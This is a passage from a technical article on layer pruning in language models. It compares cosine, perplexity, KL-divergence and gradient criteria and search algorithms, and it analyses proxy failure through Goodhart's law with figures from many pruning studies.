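| OLMo | −0.15 | 2% |

Hinostroza and colleagues then ranked the layers by score and by actual damage, for each model and dataset. The score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. Matching one of 28 ranks exactly is a strict test, but a random ranking would be wrong 96.4% of the time, so the score did only slightly better than chance. Even when they counted only serious errors, the score was wrong in 53.6% of cases.

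Layer 16 of OLMo has a low cosine score, but deleting it cuts accuracy by an average of 66% across the ten datasets, and to chance level on ARC Challenge. Hinostroza and colleagues see this as an example, in a trained model, of the amplification that their proof describes. In Pythia, layers 17 to 31 all look nearly irrelevant by cosine score, but deleting some of them does significant harm.

The test may make the score look somewhat worse than it is. Hinostroza and colleagues left out the first two and last two layers because they are obviously important, and including them would probably strengthen the correlation. Accuracy changes are also noisy, which weakens any correlation. Neither point explains OLMo's layer 16, and a score that identifies only the obviously important layers is little help in choosing among the middle ones.

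This may also explain why other studies reached more favourable conclusions. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a paper on vision models, cites two comparisons that favoured cosine similarity over other measures. One is *ReplaceMe*, in which the eight-layer runs covered the whole model. Early layers tend to make large changes, and deleting them tends to do more damage, so including them makes it easier to find a relationship between the two. A score that separates early layers from late ones can still rank the middle ones wrongly.

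The score also hardly depends on the task, which is a problem for someone who needs the model for only one. *What Matters in Transformers* (He et al., 2024) concluded from cosine scores that a layer's importance is largely the same for all tasks. Hinostroza and colleagues also found similar cosine scores across datasets, but the damage from deleting a layer varied widely. Deleting OLMo's layer 14 reduced accuracy by about 41% on mathematics and 1% on code. Deleting Mistral's layer 23 improved accuracy on mathematics by about 25% and reduced accuracy on code by about 6%.

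Calibrating on the task itself, as Gromov and colleagues suggest for single-purpose models, gained little on Llama 3 8B. Hinostroza and colleagues used cosine scores to delete a quarter of the model and tested it on eight benchmarks. Average accuracy was 59.5% when they calibrated on each benchmark's own training data and 60.1% when they used one mixture for all eight, compared with 70.0% for the unpruned model.

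However, most of the alternatives scored below 60.1%. With the same mixture of data, deleting the layers that mattered least for perplexity gave 47.1%. Three criteria that measure how much a deletion changes the model's final output gave between 53.6% and 56.2%. Only a score based directly on accuracy did better than cosine similarity.

A common objection to the cosine score, made by Hu, Xu and Zhan (2026) in *Logits-Based Block Pruning with Affine Transformations for Large Language Models*, is that it measures a local change without considering the effect on the rest of the model. They instead compare the model's final outputs with and without the layer, using only the highest-scoring tokens. An output-based score would catch the failure in the theorem, because it includes the effects of later layers. The three output-based criteria still lost to the cosine score on Llama 3 8B, although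 Hu and colleagues' own version was not among them. A small change in the output may matter more to whether the answer is right than a large one.

Some evidence favours testing outputs. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared two ways of choosing a layer to delete from Qwen3 8B. The first used centred kernel alignment, another measure of how similar two layers' activations are, and picked a layer whose deletion raised perplexity by 9.6%. The second swapped pairs of layers, measured how much the output changed, and picked a layer whose deletion raised perplexity by only 2.5%. When three layers were deleted, the increases were 24.3% and 10.2% respectively. Garcia measured perplexity, not accuracy, so the result doesn't settle which method is better for a particular task.

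### Whether reasoning needs the deep layers

A weak criterion can also mislead researchers who use pruning to find out what layers do. When Gromov and colleagues pruned Llama 2 70B by angle, accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag, which they class as reasoning tasks, began to fall with the first deletions. Accuracy on MMLU held up until they had removed many layers, even when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. They took this as initial evidence that shallow layers probably store knowledge while deeper layers matter for reasoning.

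The experiment tested only the layers selected by angle. If those include layers that arithmetic depends on, GSM8K accuracy will fall at once, even if the model could do without other layers.

Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3 8B. Pruning by cosine similarity gave the same broad pattern as before. They then used greedy deletion, scoring layers by accuracy on the task's training set. HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% with 22% of the layers removed, compared with 79% for the full model, and GSM8K accuracy barely fell after two deletions. So even for these tasks, some layers can be removed with little loss of accuracy, but pruning by cosine similarity had not identified them.

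Only part of the improvement came from using accuracy. Gromov and colleagues delete one run of adjacent layers. When Hinostroza and colleagues instead applied cosine scores one layer at a time, the drop on HellaSwag was also less abrupt. Removing two of 32 layers is a small saving, so the model may still need most of its layers for mathematics.

The rerun leaves open where the important layers are. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* by deleting single layers at known depths from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. On HellaSwag, Llama depended mainly on its early layers. Deleting one of those lowered its score by up to 30 percentage points, while deleting a middle or late layer had almost no effect and sometimes raised the score slightly. The HellaSwag results therefore give little support to the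 idea that reasoning needs deep layers.

The GSM8K results give more support, since accuracy fell sharply when middle or deep layers were removed. But the critical layers were not all deep. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, they included layers 6, 23 and 35, and the worst single-layer deletions lowered accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

The other half of the conclusion, that recalling facts doesn't need the deep layers, depends on how the test is scored. When the software compared the probabilities of the four MMLU options, Song and colleagues found serious damage only from deleting the earliest layers. When the model had to write its answer, deleting middle and deep layers also lowered accuracy substantially. Gromov and colleagues saw no such difference in Llama 2 70B, perhaps because a model with 80 layers has more redundant layers.

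The depth of the critical layers also differs between models. When Shrestha and colleagues deleted single layers, arithmetic failed after they removed deeper layers from Qwen 2.5 7B and after they removed mid-depth layers from Llama 3.1 8B. They confirmed the damage in Llama with 200 short problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, checking only the first token of the answer. The model did not have to write out any steps, so the deletions had damaged arithmetic itself. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (2025), an earlier paper by much of the same group, found that mathematical ability in Qwen models was concentrated around layer 23 and that the critical layers stayed the same after several kinds of further training.

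Cosine scores can fail to protect the layers needed for long reasoning. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) pruned Qwen3 8B with ShortGPT. Accuracy on MMLU declined gradually, but accuracy on AIME24 collapsed after they removed just the lowest-scoring layer and was near zero once they had removed 10% of the layers. AIME24 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems that take thousands of tokens of reasoning. On a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy held up after they removed one layer but not after they removed two or three. As in Gromov and colleagues' experiment, the layers were selected by score, so these results don't show that every layer is necessary for long reasoning.

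## Perplexity as a criterion, and what the average hides

The cosine score does not measure what later layers do with a change. Perplexity-based criteria account for this by measuring perplexity with each layer deleted in turn, so that the layer whose deletion raises it least can be removed. *SHIFT-LLM* (2026) still lists this rule among widely used ways to select layers.

### Deleting a layer and measuring the rise

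In *SLEB*, Song, Oh and colleagues (2024) first tried the cosine score on two of Meta's OPT models and found that it greatly increased perplexity. They suggest that later layers amplify small changes, especially those made early in the network. They instead score each layer by the model's average prediction loss when that layer is removed, which ranks the layers in the same order as perplexity.

Song and colleagues first scored every layer of OPT 6.7B once and deleted the seven lowest scorers, layers 3 to 8 and layer 10. Removing any one of these did little harm, but removing six in a row damaged the model badly. When they rescored the remaining layers after every deletion, they removed layers 6, 7, 3, 24, 18, 30 and 11, in that order, and perplexity stayed much lower. SLEB uses this greedy method with 128 passages of WikiText, and took about 1.5 hours on Llama 2 70B.

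*Shortened LLaMA* uses the same score with one-shot deletion. *BlockPruner* (Zhong, Wan and colleagues, 2025) applies it greedily to smaller units, treating each layer's attention component and feed-forward network as separate candidates and rescoring after each deletion. A 32-layer model then has 64 candidates, and removing 22 of them takes 1,177 measurements. The first units removed from Llama 2 were all attention components. Some models did worse without the rescoring. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 60.2% to 55.9% for Llama 2 7B and from 54.7% to 37.7% for Qwen1.5 7B.

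Perplexity is a useful criterion because it needs no labelled questions, avoids the extra memory needed to compute gradients, and covers the model's whole computation. In *Shortened LLaMA*, Kim and colleagues found that scores based on weight size or gradients rated the early layers as unimportant. Pruning by those scores reduced accuracy to about 35% until the researchers exempted the first four and last two layers. Pruning by perplexity kept the essential layers without that rule.

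BlockPruner had a higher average accuracy than ShortGPT, which uses cosine scores, on all six models in its main comparison. The difference was two points on Llama 2 7B and almost 16 on Qwen1.5 14B. On Llama 3 8B, with about a quarter of the model removed, BlockPruner scored 52.4% and ShortGPT 42.0%. But when Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of the same model, cosine similarity was 13 points ahead. The two comparisons used different calibration texts and benchmarks, and BlockPruner could remove half a layer at a time. It isn't clear which of these differences explains the disagreement.

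Even when the perplexity criterion keeps perplexity low, the pruned model may be less accurate than one pruned using a different score. Kim and colleagues compared the criterion with a gradient-based score, which multiplies each weight by the gradient of the loss and sums the absolute values over the layer. Both scores used the same calibration text, and all the pruned models, including Vicuna, a chat model based on LLaMA, were lightly retrained.

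| Model | Share deleted | WikiText perplexity, perplexity criterion | WikiText perplexity, gradient criterion | Accuracy, perplexity criterion | Accuracy, gradient criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 20% | 17.7 | 20.2 | 61.9% | 63.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | 35% | 23.1 | 33.2 | 55.2% | 55.4% |
| Vicuna 13B | 21% | 16.1 | 18.1 | 64.9% | 66.7% |
| Vicuna 13B | 37% | 22.1 | 34.2 | 59.1% | 61.4% |

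In every row, the perplexity criterion gave lower perplexity and lower accuracy than the gradient criterion, although one of the accuracy differences is negligible. The lower accuracy is surprising because the gradient score only estimates how much the loss will rise, while the perplexity criterion measures it directly. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) also found that the gradient criterion consistently did better on an instruction-tuned model, at pruning ratios of 20% and 40%.

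Perplexity and accuracy also favour different methods in the SLEB results. With 20% of Llama 2 7B removed, SLEB had a perplexity of 12.3 on C4, compared with 26.1 for SliceGPT, which narrows the weight matrices. But SliceGPT had the higher average accuracy, 58.2% against 56.8%, and the 13B and 70B models showed the same pattern. Part of the perplexity gap probably comes from the choice of text, because SliceGPT does much worse when the test text differs from the calibration text.

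### A few decisive tokens

Perplexity gives every token the same weight, but success on a task can depend on very few of them. Suppose a calibration text has 1,000 tokens, and 10 of these decide the answers to questions. The model gives each decisive token a probability of 0.90, which is a loss of 0.105 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). On the other 990 tokens its loss averages 2.0 nats. Its perplexity is

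$$\exp\left(\frac{990 \times 2.0 + 10 \times 0.105}{1000}\right) \approx 7.25$$

Deleting layer A lowers the probability of each decisive token to 0.10, a loss of 2.303 nats, and changes nothing else. The model then gets most answers wrong, but its perplexity rises only 2%, to 7.41.

Deleting layer B instead leaves the answers unchanged and adds 0.03 nats to the loss on each of the other tokens, which lowers their probabilities by about 3%. Few users would notice, but perplexity rises to 7.47. Pruning by perplexity therefore removes layer A.

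Long written solutions make the problem worse, because small errors compound. If a solution needs ten correct numbers and the model has a 99% chance of sampling each one correctly, it gets all ten right about 90% of the time. If the chance per number falls to 90%, it gets all ten right only 35% of the time. In a 1,000-token text containing those ten numbers, the drop from 99% to 90% raises perplexity by 0.1%.

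Song and colleagues found that SLEB's perplexity results depended little on whether they calibrated on WikiText or C4. Both corpora are general text, so swapping one for the other would not reveal a loss of ability on a particular task. Text from the target task has a larger share of decisive tokens, though even a worked solution to a mathematics problem is mostly ordinary words.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports a case in which average perplexity hid the loss of a narrow ability. It tested whether eight small models could still define rare words after quantization, which shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. Perplexity identified the versions that were completely unusable. But models did not lose the meanings of rare words at any particular perplexity, and similar losses could come with very different rises in perplexity. The paper attributes this to common tokens dominating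 the average.

### Gains that offset losses

Perplexity can also stay the same while a model changes a great deal. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a gain on one token can offset a loss on another. If the probability of one token falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and that of another rises from 0.4 to 0.8, perplexity does not change.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, saw this pattern in quantized models. The changes in log-probability for each token of a Wikipedia text looked like noise spread evenly around zero. Even large noise of this kind leaves the average log-probability, and therefore perplexity, unchanged, but the text the model writes gets worse as the noise grows. Dutta and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since it isn't clear that compression behaves exactly like added noise.

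They recommend also reporting the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the compressed model's probabilities are from the original's:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log\frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability the original model gives token $v$ at position $t$, and $q_t(v)$ is the compressed model's. Each position contributes zero if the two models' distributions are identical there and a positive amount otherwise, so changes at different positions cannot cancel. In the two-token example, if each token has only one alternative, the positions contribute 0.33 and 0.38.

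There is a limit to how much can cancel in perplexity. If the original model wrote the text itself by sampling, the expected rise in loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\left[\log p(v) - \log q(v)\right] = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

which is the KL divergence. On such text, gains cannot fully offset losses on average unless the two models are identical. Full cancellation requires text that the original model predicts imperfectly. Dutta and colleagues mostly tested chat models, whose predictions may fit Wikipedia articles rather poorly, so cancellation may have been unusually strong.

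Accuracy can hide changes in the same way. Dutta and colleagues counted "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right. As they removed the last layers of Llama 2 13B one after another, MMLU accuracy barely changed at first, but the number of flips rose almost in a straight line.

Many wrong answers become right after compression because a model is usually less sure of its wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes them more often. In one 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 3.7% of the correct answers changed, compared with 9.5% of the incorrect ones. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) found that compressing mixture-of-experts models flipped many answers even when the net change was small.

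Flips matter most to someone who needs the pruned model to behave like the original. Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy might be enough for someone with a single task and a test that closely matches it. KL divergence also counts any departure from the original as damage, even one that corrects a mistake.

KL divergence has the same problem with decisive tokens, because it is also an average over positions. In the 1,000-token example, deleting layer A gives a KL divergence of only about 0.018, if each decisive token has one alternative. Even when KL divergence is small, the most likely token can change at a noticeable number of positions. When a small disturbance doubles in size, the divergence roughly quadruples, but the number of these changes only about doubles. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the number of changed tokens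 with the square root of the divergence.

Distance from the original model has a mixed record as a pruning criterion. Zhong and colleagues compared perplexity with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence, in eight tests on Llama 2. Perplexity gave higher accuracy in all eight, but only by 0.1 to 1.3 points, and the pruning ratios did not match exactly. In the comparison by Hinostroza and colleagues, the three criteria based on changes in the output beat perplexity by 6.5 to 9 points.

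### Confidence and the order of the options

Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on which option gets the highest score, as Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, points out. Perplexity depends on how high the probabilities are. Suppose the original model gives the right option a log-probability of −10 and the wrong one −12:

| Model | Right option | Wrong option | Extra loss on the right option | Answer |
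|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −10.0 | −12.0 | | Right |
| Pruned model 1 | −15.0 | −17.0 | 5.0 | Right |
| Pruned model 2 | −10.4 | −10.3 | 0.4 | Wrong |

The first pruned model has lost far more of its ability to predict the right option's text than the second, but it still answers correctly. The second has lost little of that ability, but it now scores the wrong option as high as the right one. Perplexity measured on the right answers would favour the second model, because the calculation leaves out the wrong option's score.

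Perplexity also depends on confidence. Suppose two models each have to choose between two tokens. One is right 90% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.90, so its perplexity is 1.38. The other is right 92% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 0.99. When it is wrong, it has given the correct token a probability of only 0.01, which raises its perplexity to 1.46. Selecting the model with the lower perplexity would therefore reject the more accurate one. The second model would have to be right more than 93.1% of the time to have the lower perplexity.

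Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) analyse this trade-off in general in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. They find that a more confident model has lower perplexity only if its accuracy also rises enough. They also prove that if a transformer of a certain kind predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence on which it has very low perplexity but makes a wrong prediction. Like the theorem about cosine scores, this result shows that such a failure exists, but not how common it is.

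### How well perplexity predicts accuracy

Xu measured the relationship on Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of many sizes, using WikiText perplexity and six multiple-choice benchmarks. In one of these, PIQA, the model chooses which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work.

| Benchmark | What the software scores | Correlation with perplexity | Share of the variation in accuracy that perplexity accounts for |
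|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | A sequence of tokens | 0.77 | 59% |
| PIQA | A sequence of tokens | 0.75 | 56% |
| ARC Easy | A sequence of tokens | 0.68 | 46% |
| ARC Challenge | A sequence of tokens | 0.62 | 38% |
| Winogrande | A sequence of tokens | 0.45 | 20% |
| BoolQ | One token | 0.20 | 4% |

Xu attributes the low figure for BoolQ partly to its scoring, since the probability of a single token is less related to perplexity than the probability of a whole sentence. For Winogrande, Xu's explanation is adversarial filtering, in which the developers removed questions that a model could answer from superficial patterns in the wording. But HellaSwag's developers also used adversarial filtering, and HellaSwag has the highest correlation of the six benchmarks. These explanations are tentative because they rest on only six benchmarks.

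This study used low-rank compression, which replaces a weight matrix with the product of two smaller ones, so its figures may not carry over exactly to pruning. However, the BlockPruner results show a similar weakness on Winogrande. BlockPruner's models had lower perplexity than ShortGPT's in all six cases, but ShortGPT's did better on Winogrande in five. On Qwen1.5 7B, ShortGPT scored 62.1% and BlockPruner scored 55.6%.

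Xu's data also mix large and small models with mild and severe compression, which tends to make a proxy look better than it is. Ali, Niar and Talbi (2026), in *Multi-Objective Structured Pruning of LLMs for Latency and Model Size Optimization*, ran a test closer to the choice a pruner faces. They compared versions of Llama 2 7B pruned to the same target ratio and correlated each of two proxies with average accuracy. A good proxy would have a correlation close to −1.

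| Target pruning ratio | KL divergence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | −0.967 | −0.358 |
| 50% | +0.417 | −0.828 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is the better guide for moderate pruning and perplexity for aggressive pruning. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. They tested one model, with about eight to ten candidates at each pruning ratio, and correlations of −0.358 and +0.417 could easily arise by chance in such a small sample. At 50% pruning, their Llama model averaged about 39% accuracy on benchmarks where guessing would average 33%, so there was little accuracy above chance left to predict.

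Their pruning searches also showed no clear advantage for KL divergence or perplexity. When the searches also minimised the number of weights, accuracy was 59.3% with KL divergence and 58.2% with perplexity. When they minimised running time instead, perplexity did better, with 57.3% against 56.5%.

All these benchmarks are multiple choice. For tasks that require written answers, the most useful evidence comes from experiments that delete one layer at a time. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing certain layers severely damaged performance on GSM8K and on HumanEval+, a programming benchmark. The quality of news summaries declined comparatively little, except when a deletion made the model's text degenerate. So a model can still write acceptable prose after losing a layer it needs for arithmetic, and low perplexity on Wikipedia text would be weak evidence that it can still calculate.

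*The Perplexity Trap*, a small personal study from January 2026, removed each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B in turn and measured each shortened model's perplexity on WikiText and its accuracy on 100 arithmetic questions from GSM8K. Removing layer 11 raised perplexity the least, by 0.74, but reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 48% to 22%.

With 100 questions, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about five points, so a drop of 26 points is too large to be noise. The drops for the next four layers in the perplexity ranking range from 17 to 28 points. In Mistral 7B, the drops for the five safest layers are only 7 to 13 points, much closer to the margin of error.

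Across all 32 layers, the study found almost no correlation between the rise in perplexity and the loss of accuracy in either model. However, with so few layers and questions, it could have missed a moderate correlation. Its perplexity figures are also unusual. The unpruned Llama model scored 15.3 on WikiText, while *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) gives 6.24 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the two must have measured it differently.

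## Choosing the best-scoring candidate and Goodhart's law

A criterion such as perplexity or cosine similarity can score the deletion of one layer, but the user needs to choose a set of layers to delete. There are about 3.4 million ways to delete seven of 32 layers, 94 million ways to delete nine of 36, and 2.3 billion ways to delete 11 of 40. These are too many to measure, so a pruner either combines the scores of single layers or searches through some of the possible sets and keeps the one with the best score.

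### Deletions do not add up

Let $\Delta(S)$ be the rise in loss after deleting a set of layers $S$. Deleting the layers with the lowest individual scores gives the best set if the damage is additive, so that for any two sets $A$ and $B$ with no layer in common

$$\Delta(A \cup B) = \Delta(A) + \Delta(B)$$

Layers that make much the same correction break this rule, as described earlier, and so do layers that cancel each other. Suppose one layer adds 5 to a coordinate and a later layer subtracts 5. Deleting either layer leaves the coordinate wrong by 5, but deleting both leaves it right. Pruning by single-layer scores would keep both layers, although both could be removed together without harm.

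In real models, deleting more can even repair some of the damage. *EvoPress* (Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2024) compares two pruned versions of Llama 3 8B, where the second has all the deletions of the first plus others. The second has a lower perplexity on both WikiText (24.4, compared with 188.0 for the first) and C4 (35.5, compared with 147.3).

Sieberling and colleagues note that methods based on single-layer scores still work fairly well, which suggests that the damage from deleting several layers is roughly the sum of the damage from deleting each one. Their own method starts from one set of deletions, makes small swaps between deleted and surviving parts, and keeps a change if it brings the model's outputs closer to the original's. To check the method, they measured all 8,008 ways of deleting 12 layers of Llama 3 8B in adjacent pairs. Their search found the best combination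 after 56 evaluations.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SliMOO*, use single-layer scores only to suggest which sets of layers to try deleting, and judge each set as a whole. When they deleted a quarter of the layers of Llama 3.1 70B, average accuracy with these suggestions was 34.4% on mathematics and 39.1% on code, compared with 32.7% and 36.0% without them.

A good search can therefore get close to the set with the best score. That helps the user only if the best-scoring set is also good at the task.

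### Four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people often group under this name, three of which can occur in pruning.

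**Regressional Goodhart** affects every imperfect proxy. Such a proxy equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest score also favours a high error. For example, a set of layers may look safe to delete because the model happened not to need them for the few calibration texts.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a formula that omits higher-order terms because they are small where people observed the relationship. Optimal Brain Damage closely fits this description because its predictions failed once enough parameters were gone for the neglected terms to matter. A score measured by deleting one layer from an intact model has the same weakness when the pruner uses it to choose nine layers to delete.

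**Causal Goodhart** can arise only if someone intervenes on the proxy. Picking from a list of finished candidates doesn't cause it, because picking changes none of them, but adjusting the surviving weights to improve the score can. Low reconstruction error may go with good performance because both result from deleting unimportant weights, whereas adjusting the surviving weights lowers the error in a different way. This may be why such adjustments failed to improve accuracy after SparseGPT pruning in the Llama 7B experiment described earlier, although overfitting could also explain it.

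**Adversarial Goodhart** requires another agent with different goals, such as a teacher who changes students' grades because a regulator judges schools by them. It does not apply to the selection step, because the weights are fixed before anyone computes a score and no layer changes its behaviour to avoid deletion.

### The best of 1,000 candidates

As a simple example of the regressional case, suppose each candidate's performance on the target task is $G$ and its proxy score is $P = G + N$, where $N$ is the error. $G$ and $N$ are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy score then has variance 2 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$.

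The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. The best proxy score among 1,000 candidates therefore averages $1.41 \times 3.24 \approx 4.6$. For normal variables with mean 0, the expected performance of a candidate with proxy score $p$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid P = p] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G) + \mathrm{Var}(N)}\,p = \frac{p}{2}$$

so the chosen candidate's true performance averages only 2.3. The other half of its score is error. If the user could measure performance directly, the best candidate would average 3.24.

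Searching through more candidates increases both the true performance and the error in the best proxy score. With a million candidates, the best score averages 6.9 and that candidate's true performance averages 3.4. In this model, a higher score always means higher expected performance, so selecting for it still helps, but by less than the score suggests.

That reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors produce only a weak form of the law, but if very large errors are common enough, the proxy and the goal can be negatively correlated among the highest scorers. Pruning often makes perplexity extremely bad, but a pruned model rarely predicts text much better than the original, so this problem is somewhat less likely when perplexity is the proxy.

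Even with normally distributed errors, the proxy predicts performance poorly among the top-scoring candidates. In the example, the correlation between proxy and performance is 0.71 across all candidates but only about 0.30 among the 1% with the highest proxy scores, because their scores are so similar that differences in error matter more.

More calibration text reduces the error that comes from the particular texts in the sample, but not the error that comes from measuring the wrong thing. If each source contributes half the error variance, unlimited text would raise the chosen candidate's expected performance from 2.3 to 2.6, still well short of 3.24.

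An error that all the candidates share is less of a problem. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) treats it separately from the errors specific to each candidate. If scores on the calibration text underestimate the damage to arithmetic equally for every set of layers, the ranking stays the same, but it goes wrong when they underestimate the damage more for some sets than for others.

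Hu and Tang measured the effect of selection in language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. These experiments changed instructions instead of deleting layers, so the excess may be different for pruned models. But anyone who picks a pruned model by its accuracy on a few dozen questions should expect an inflated score. Testing the chosen model on questions that weren't used in the selection removes this bias on average.

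### The comparison with reward models

The best-known measurements of Goodhart's law in language models come from reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers can use a reward model to pick the best-scoring of many answers, much as they can pick the best-scoring set of deletions when pruning.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model play the part of the human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then selected answers with the smaller models, from up to 60,000 candidates per prompt. As selection became stronger, the true reward first rose and then fell. They fitted it with

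$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the answers after selection and before it, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for a given reward model. Normally distributed errors alone could not cause the fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal variant. A reward model might learn that longer answers are better, for example, and keep favouring length beyond the point where it helps.

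In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose from up to 8,192 answers. The peak gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further gain needed far more data. They liken selecting an answer to choosing among independent normal draws with noisy feedback, which is similar to the example of 1,000 candidates.

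For problems with checkable answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports that whether extra candidates help depends on how the highest scores of wrong answers compare with those of right answers.

Pruning differs from selection with a reward model because most pruning criteria measure damage to a model that already works. The unchanged original model has a perfect score and can do the task. A reward model has no such reference point, and the answer it scores highest may be a bad one. The KL divergence also measures different things in the two cases. With reward models it measures how far selection for a higher reward has moved the answers, but in pruning it measures the damage that the search tries to minimise.

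This does not make strong selection safe, because no candidate can reach a perfect score once the user has fixed how many layers to delete. However, pruning results show little sign of the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues saw. When Li and colleagues ran their search for 20, 30 and 40 generations, accuracy was 29.5%, 34.4% and 35.4% on mathematics, and 35.8%, 39.1% and 37.9% on code. Their search used task data and tried only a few thousand candidates, so a longer search on a worse proxy might still do harm.

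### Seven search algorithms and two objectives

In an April 2026 study, also listed for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues compared the effect of the search with the effect of the score. They deleted seven or nine layers from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B without retraining. The score was either perplexity on C4 or a task likelihood margin, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers to commonsense questions. Each score used 64 calibration examples.

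For each objective they ran seven search algorithms, namely one-shot deletion, greedy deletion and five others:

- **Beam search** works like greedy deletion but keeps the five best partial sets at each step.
- **A genetic algorithm** combines and mutates sets.
- **Bayesian optimisation** uses earlier results to choose which set to try next, for 200 trials.
- **Constrained binary optimisation** treats the choice of the whole set as one problem.
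- **Fast block select** repeatedly refines a starting set.

Using perplexity as the objective mostly removed a continuous run of middle to late layers, while using the margin removed layers that were more spread out. According to the study's ICML abstract, the objective "may play a larger role" than the algorithm in determining which layers appear redundant.

The algorithms agreed more about which layers to delete from the Llama models than from Qwen3. Kim and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of layers that two algorithms both deleted by the number that at least one of them deleted. With perplexity as the objective, the overlap averaged 0.63 on the Llama models, about the same as for two sets of nine layers that share seven. Random sets would average roughly 0.12 to 0.16. On Qwen3 the average was 0.36, and one pair of algorithms chose seven layers each with none in common.

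The choice of objective greatly changed perplexity but hardly changed accuracy. When the one-shot method deleted nine layers from Qwen3, average perplexity on three text collections was 32 with perplexity as the objective and about 54,000 with the margin as the objective. Accuracy was 54.7% and 53.3%, respectively.

The later version of *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* therefore limits its main conclusion to perplexity and the pattern of deletions. Changing the objective shifted accuracy by at most 5.8 points, while changing the algorithm shifted it by up to 7.5. On the Llama models, the algorithms mostly differed by two to three points. The table gives the average accuracy on six benchmarks across the seven algorithms, with the lowest and highest results in brackets.

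| Model | Layers deleted | Accuracy, perplexity objective | Accuracy, margin objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 58.2% (57.1–60.3) | 60.0% (57.7–62.5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 | 55.5% (54.4–56.4) | 55.9% (53.6–56.7) |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 59.8% (56.1–62.4) | 58.6% (55.4–61.0) |
| Qwen3 8B | 9 | 54.7% (52.5–56.4) | 56.5% (53.1–60.6) |

The margin's advantage is small, and it did worse on Qwen3 with seven layers deleted. This is surprising because its calibration questions came from the training sets of commonsense benchmarks much like the ones used for testing.

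More thorough searches also helped little. Beam search reached a lower perplexity on C4 test text than one-shot deletion in all six combinations of model and number of layers, but its accuracy was lower in four of them and 0.6 points lower on average. Since its perplexity was also lower on new text, overfitting to the 64 calibration examples cannot fully explain the lower accuracy.

However, that small loss comes entirely from BoolQ, the benchmark of yes-or-no questions. Without BoolQ, beam search is 0.6 points better on average. BoolQ scores can swing widely in damaged models. One pruned model in the study scored 62.17% and another 37.83%, which are the scores for always answering yes and always answering no. These results suggest that better perplexity brought no reliable gain in accuracy, but they don't show that it did harm.

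### How far the rankings disagree

Within each combination, the study also ranked the seven pruned models by perplexity and by accuracy. The two rankings mostly disagreed when perplexity was the objective. They disagreed most for Llama 3 8B with seven layers deleted, where the models pruned by one-shot deletion and Bayesian optimisation had the lowest perplexity (19.4) and the lowest accuracy (55.5%), while the model pruned by fast block select had the highest perplexity (22.6) and the highest accuracy (58.2%).

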